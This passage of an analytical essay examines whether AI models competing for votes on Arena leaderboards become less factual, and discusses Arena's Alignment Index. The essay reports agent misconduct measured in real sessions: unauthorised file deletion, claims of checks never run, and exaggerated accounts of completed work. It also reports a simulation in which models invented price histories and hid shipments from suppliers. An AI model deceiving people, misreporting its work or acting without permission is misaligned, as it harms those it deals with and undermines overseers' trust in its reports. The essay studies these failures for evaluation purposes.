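A's lead falls from 35 points to 17. A change of that size could alter which model comes first, because only a few points separate the leading models. But Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) says users have to turn the adjustment on in the filters, so it doesn't help a company that wants a good place in the default ranking.

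### Newer models with more votes and fewer true claims

Comparing models from the same company removes some differences between developers. Arena identified several models that were more factual than their successors. The table pairs three of them with a successor and gives each model's place in the text ranking of 22 November. The pairing is the author's own.

| Company | More factual model | Place | Less factual successor | Place |
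|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95th | Gemini 3 Pro | 24th |
| SpaceX | Grok 4 | 160th | Grok 4.1 | 60th |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 47th | Claude Opus 4.6 | 7th |

In each case voters favoured the model that got a larger share of its facts wrong. Length and formatting should explain little of this, because the default ranking adjusts for both. SpaceX later made its models more factual again, and voters liked one of them, Grok 4.3, much less.

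These pairs show that a company can climb the leaderboard while its answers become less factual, but they don't show that competing for votes caused the decline. The newer models also improved at other things, such as programming, and voters may have rewarded those improvements. The pairs come from the cases Arena singled out, and not every company followed the same pattern. OpenAI's models steadily improved on both measures, and Meta's Muse Spark became much more factual between its first version and version 1.1.

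Vote scores have risen at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's factual scores have risen steadily with them. Google's and Anthropic's factual scores stayed roughly level during the year to July 2026. At most companies, vote scores rose without a matching gain or a large loss in accuracy.

Flattery may explain some of the gap in rank between two of OpenAI's older models. The flattering version of GPT-4o from late March 2025 was still 101st in Arena's November 2026 ranking, while GPT-5 Chat, from the less agreeable generation that followed, was 126th. Style control doesn't adjust for flattery. However, the two models differed in many other ways, and most people who compared GPT-4o with its rivals probably did so in 2025, when voters may have been easier to please.

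Arena (2026) released the entire history of its leaderboards in April 2026 and has also published several sets of conversations. Researchers could use both to study whether a company's answers became longer or more flattering before its rank rose. If so, the change in style might have helped the company climb. It would be better evidence that companies were responding to votes if they changed their style only after a rival with that style had overtaken them.

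### The Alignment Index

Accuracy matters in a different way when an AI agent edits files or runs programs, because the user may rely on its account of what it did. Arena launched its Alignment Index on 8 October 2026 to measure this kind of reliability. It compares 27 models across 90,000 sessions in which agents did real work for users. Failures it measures include:

- Unauthorised actions, such as deleting files without permission.
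- False attribution, which means crediting something to a source it did not come from.
- Deceptive completion, such as claiming to have run a check that the agent never ran.

This is closer than a chat vote to what people need from an assistant they can't watch all the time. The sessions cover a wide range of work. In one week, Arena counted 160,480 agent tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% involved research and looking things up.

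Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models on the index. Opus 5.5 was fifth in text votes in November, while Grok 4.7 joined the text leaderboard in September but was not in the top 15. Models can therefore score well whether or not they are near the top in votes. Up to 26 October, Arena's log of changes had no text score for GPT-6.1 Sol and no mention of Gemini 4 Carbon, the current vote leader, which was probably too new for the first edition of the index. Arena found that newer generations generally did better on the index, which counts against a general decline in honesty while companies competed for votes.

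Small differences on Arena's index may mean little. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to search real coding sessions for misconduct and found severe overselling, in which an agent greatly exaggerates what it has achieved, in 1.8% of them. Arena's index has about 3,300 sessions per model on average. If 1.8% of those contained such a failure, the rate would be based on about 60 failures and have a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The index could then distinguish a model that fails 1.8% of the time from one that fails 3% of the time, but not from one that fails 2% of the time. According to the same paper, comparisons are also unreliable when models do not receive sessions at random, because a model that people choose for harder jobs has more chances to fail.

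A model can also be honest with its user and dishonest with someone else. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year and tried to make as much money as it could. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from them. Two weeks later, both models were among the best on Arena's index. Deceiving a supplier could increase a model's profit in the simulation, whereas an agent that deceives its own user about a finished task usually gains little.

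### How a positive correlation can hide a loss of accuracy

Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so they can be both better liked and more accurate even if competing for votes makes every model worse than it would otherwise be. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including several kinds of honesty. Models that behaved well in one respect tended to behave well in others, and a general factor explained much of the variation. The paper also cites earlier work showing that many safety tests largely track general capability.

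In this invented example, four companies have models with ability levels from 1 to 4. Each company can add charm to its model, such as warm reassurance and confident claims. Each level of ability adds 30 points to a model's vote score and 8 percentage points to its accuracy. Each unit of charm adds 20 points to the vote score but lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points. The companies with stronger models also add more charm.

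| Model | Ability | Charm | Vote score | Accuracy | Accuracy without charm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1,430 | 68% | 68% |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1,480 | 74% | 76% |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1,530 | 80% | 84% |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1,580 | 86% | 92% |

Vote score and accuracy rise together in equal steps, so their correlation is 1. The top-ranked model is therefore the most accurate, but it would make 8 errors per hundred answers instead of 14 if its maker had not added charm.

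If all four companies removed the charm, the ranking would stay the same and every model except A would become more accurate. But if only D's maker removed it, D's score would fall to 1,520 and C would take first place. Each company therefore has a reason to keep the charm as long as its rivals do.

The published correlations, including the 0.717 between the French votes and a capability index, can't reveal a loss of this kind. A weak correlation wouldn't prove one either, because votes would be a poor guide to accuracy if some companies used much more charm than others, even if charm had no effect on accuracy.

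A better comparison would hold ability fixed. In the example, a second model with ability 4 and no charm would score 1,520 and be 92% accurate, while D scores 1,580 and is 86% accurate. The difference would directly show how much accuracy is lost to charm. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments on warmth came close to this comparison by training the same models in different styles, though without votes.
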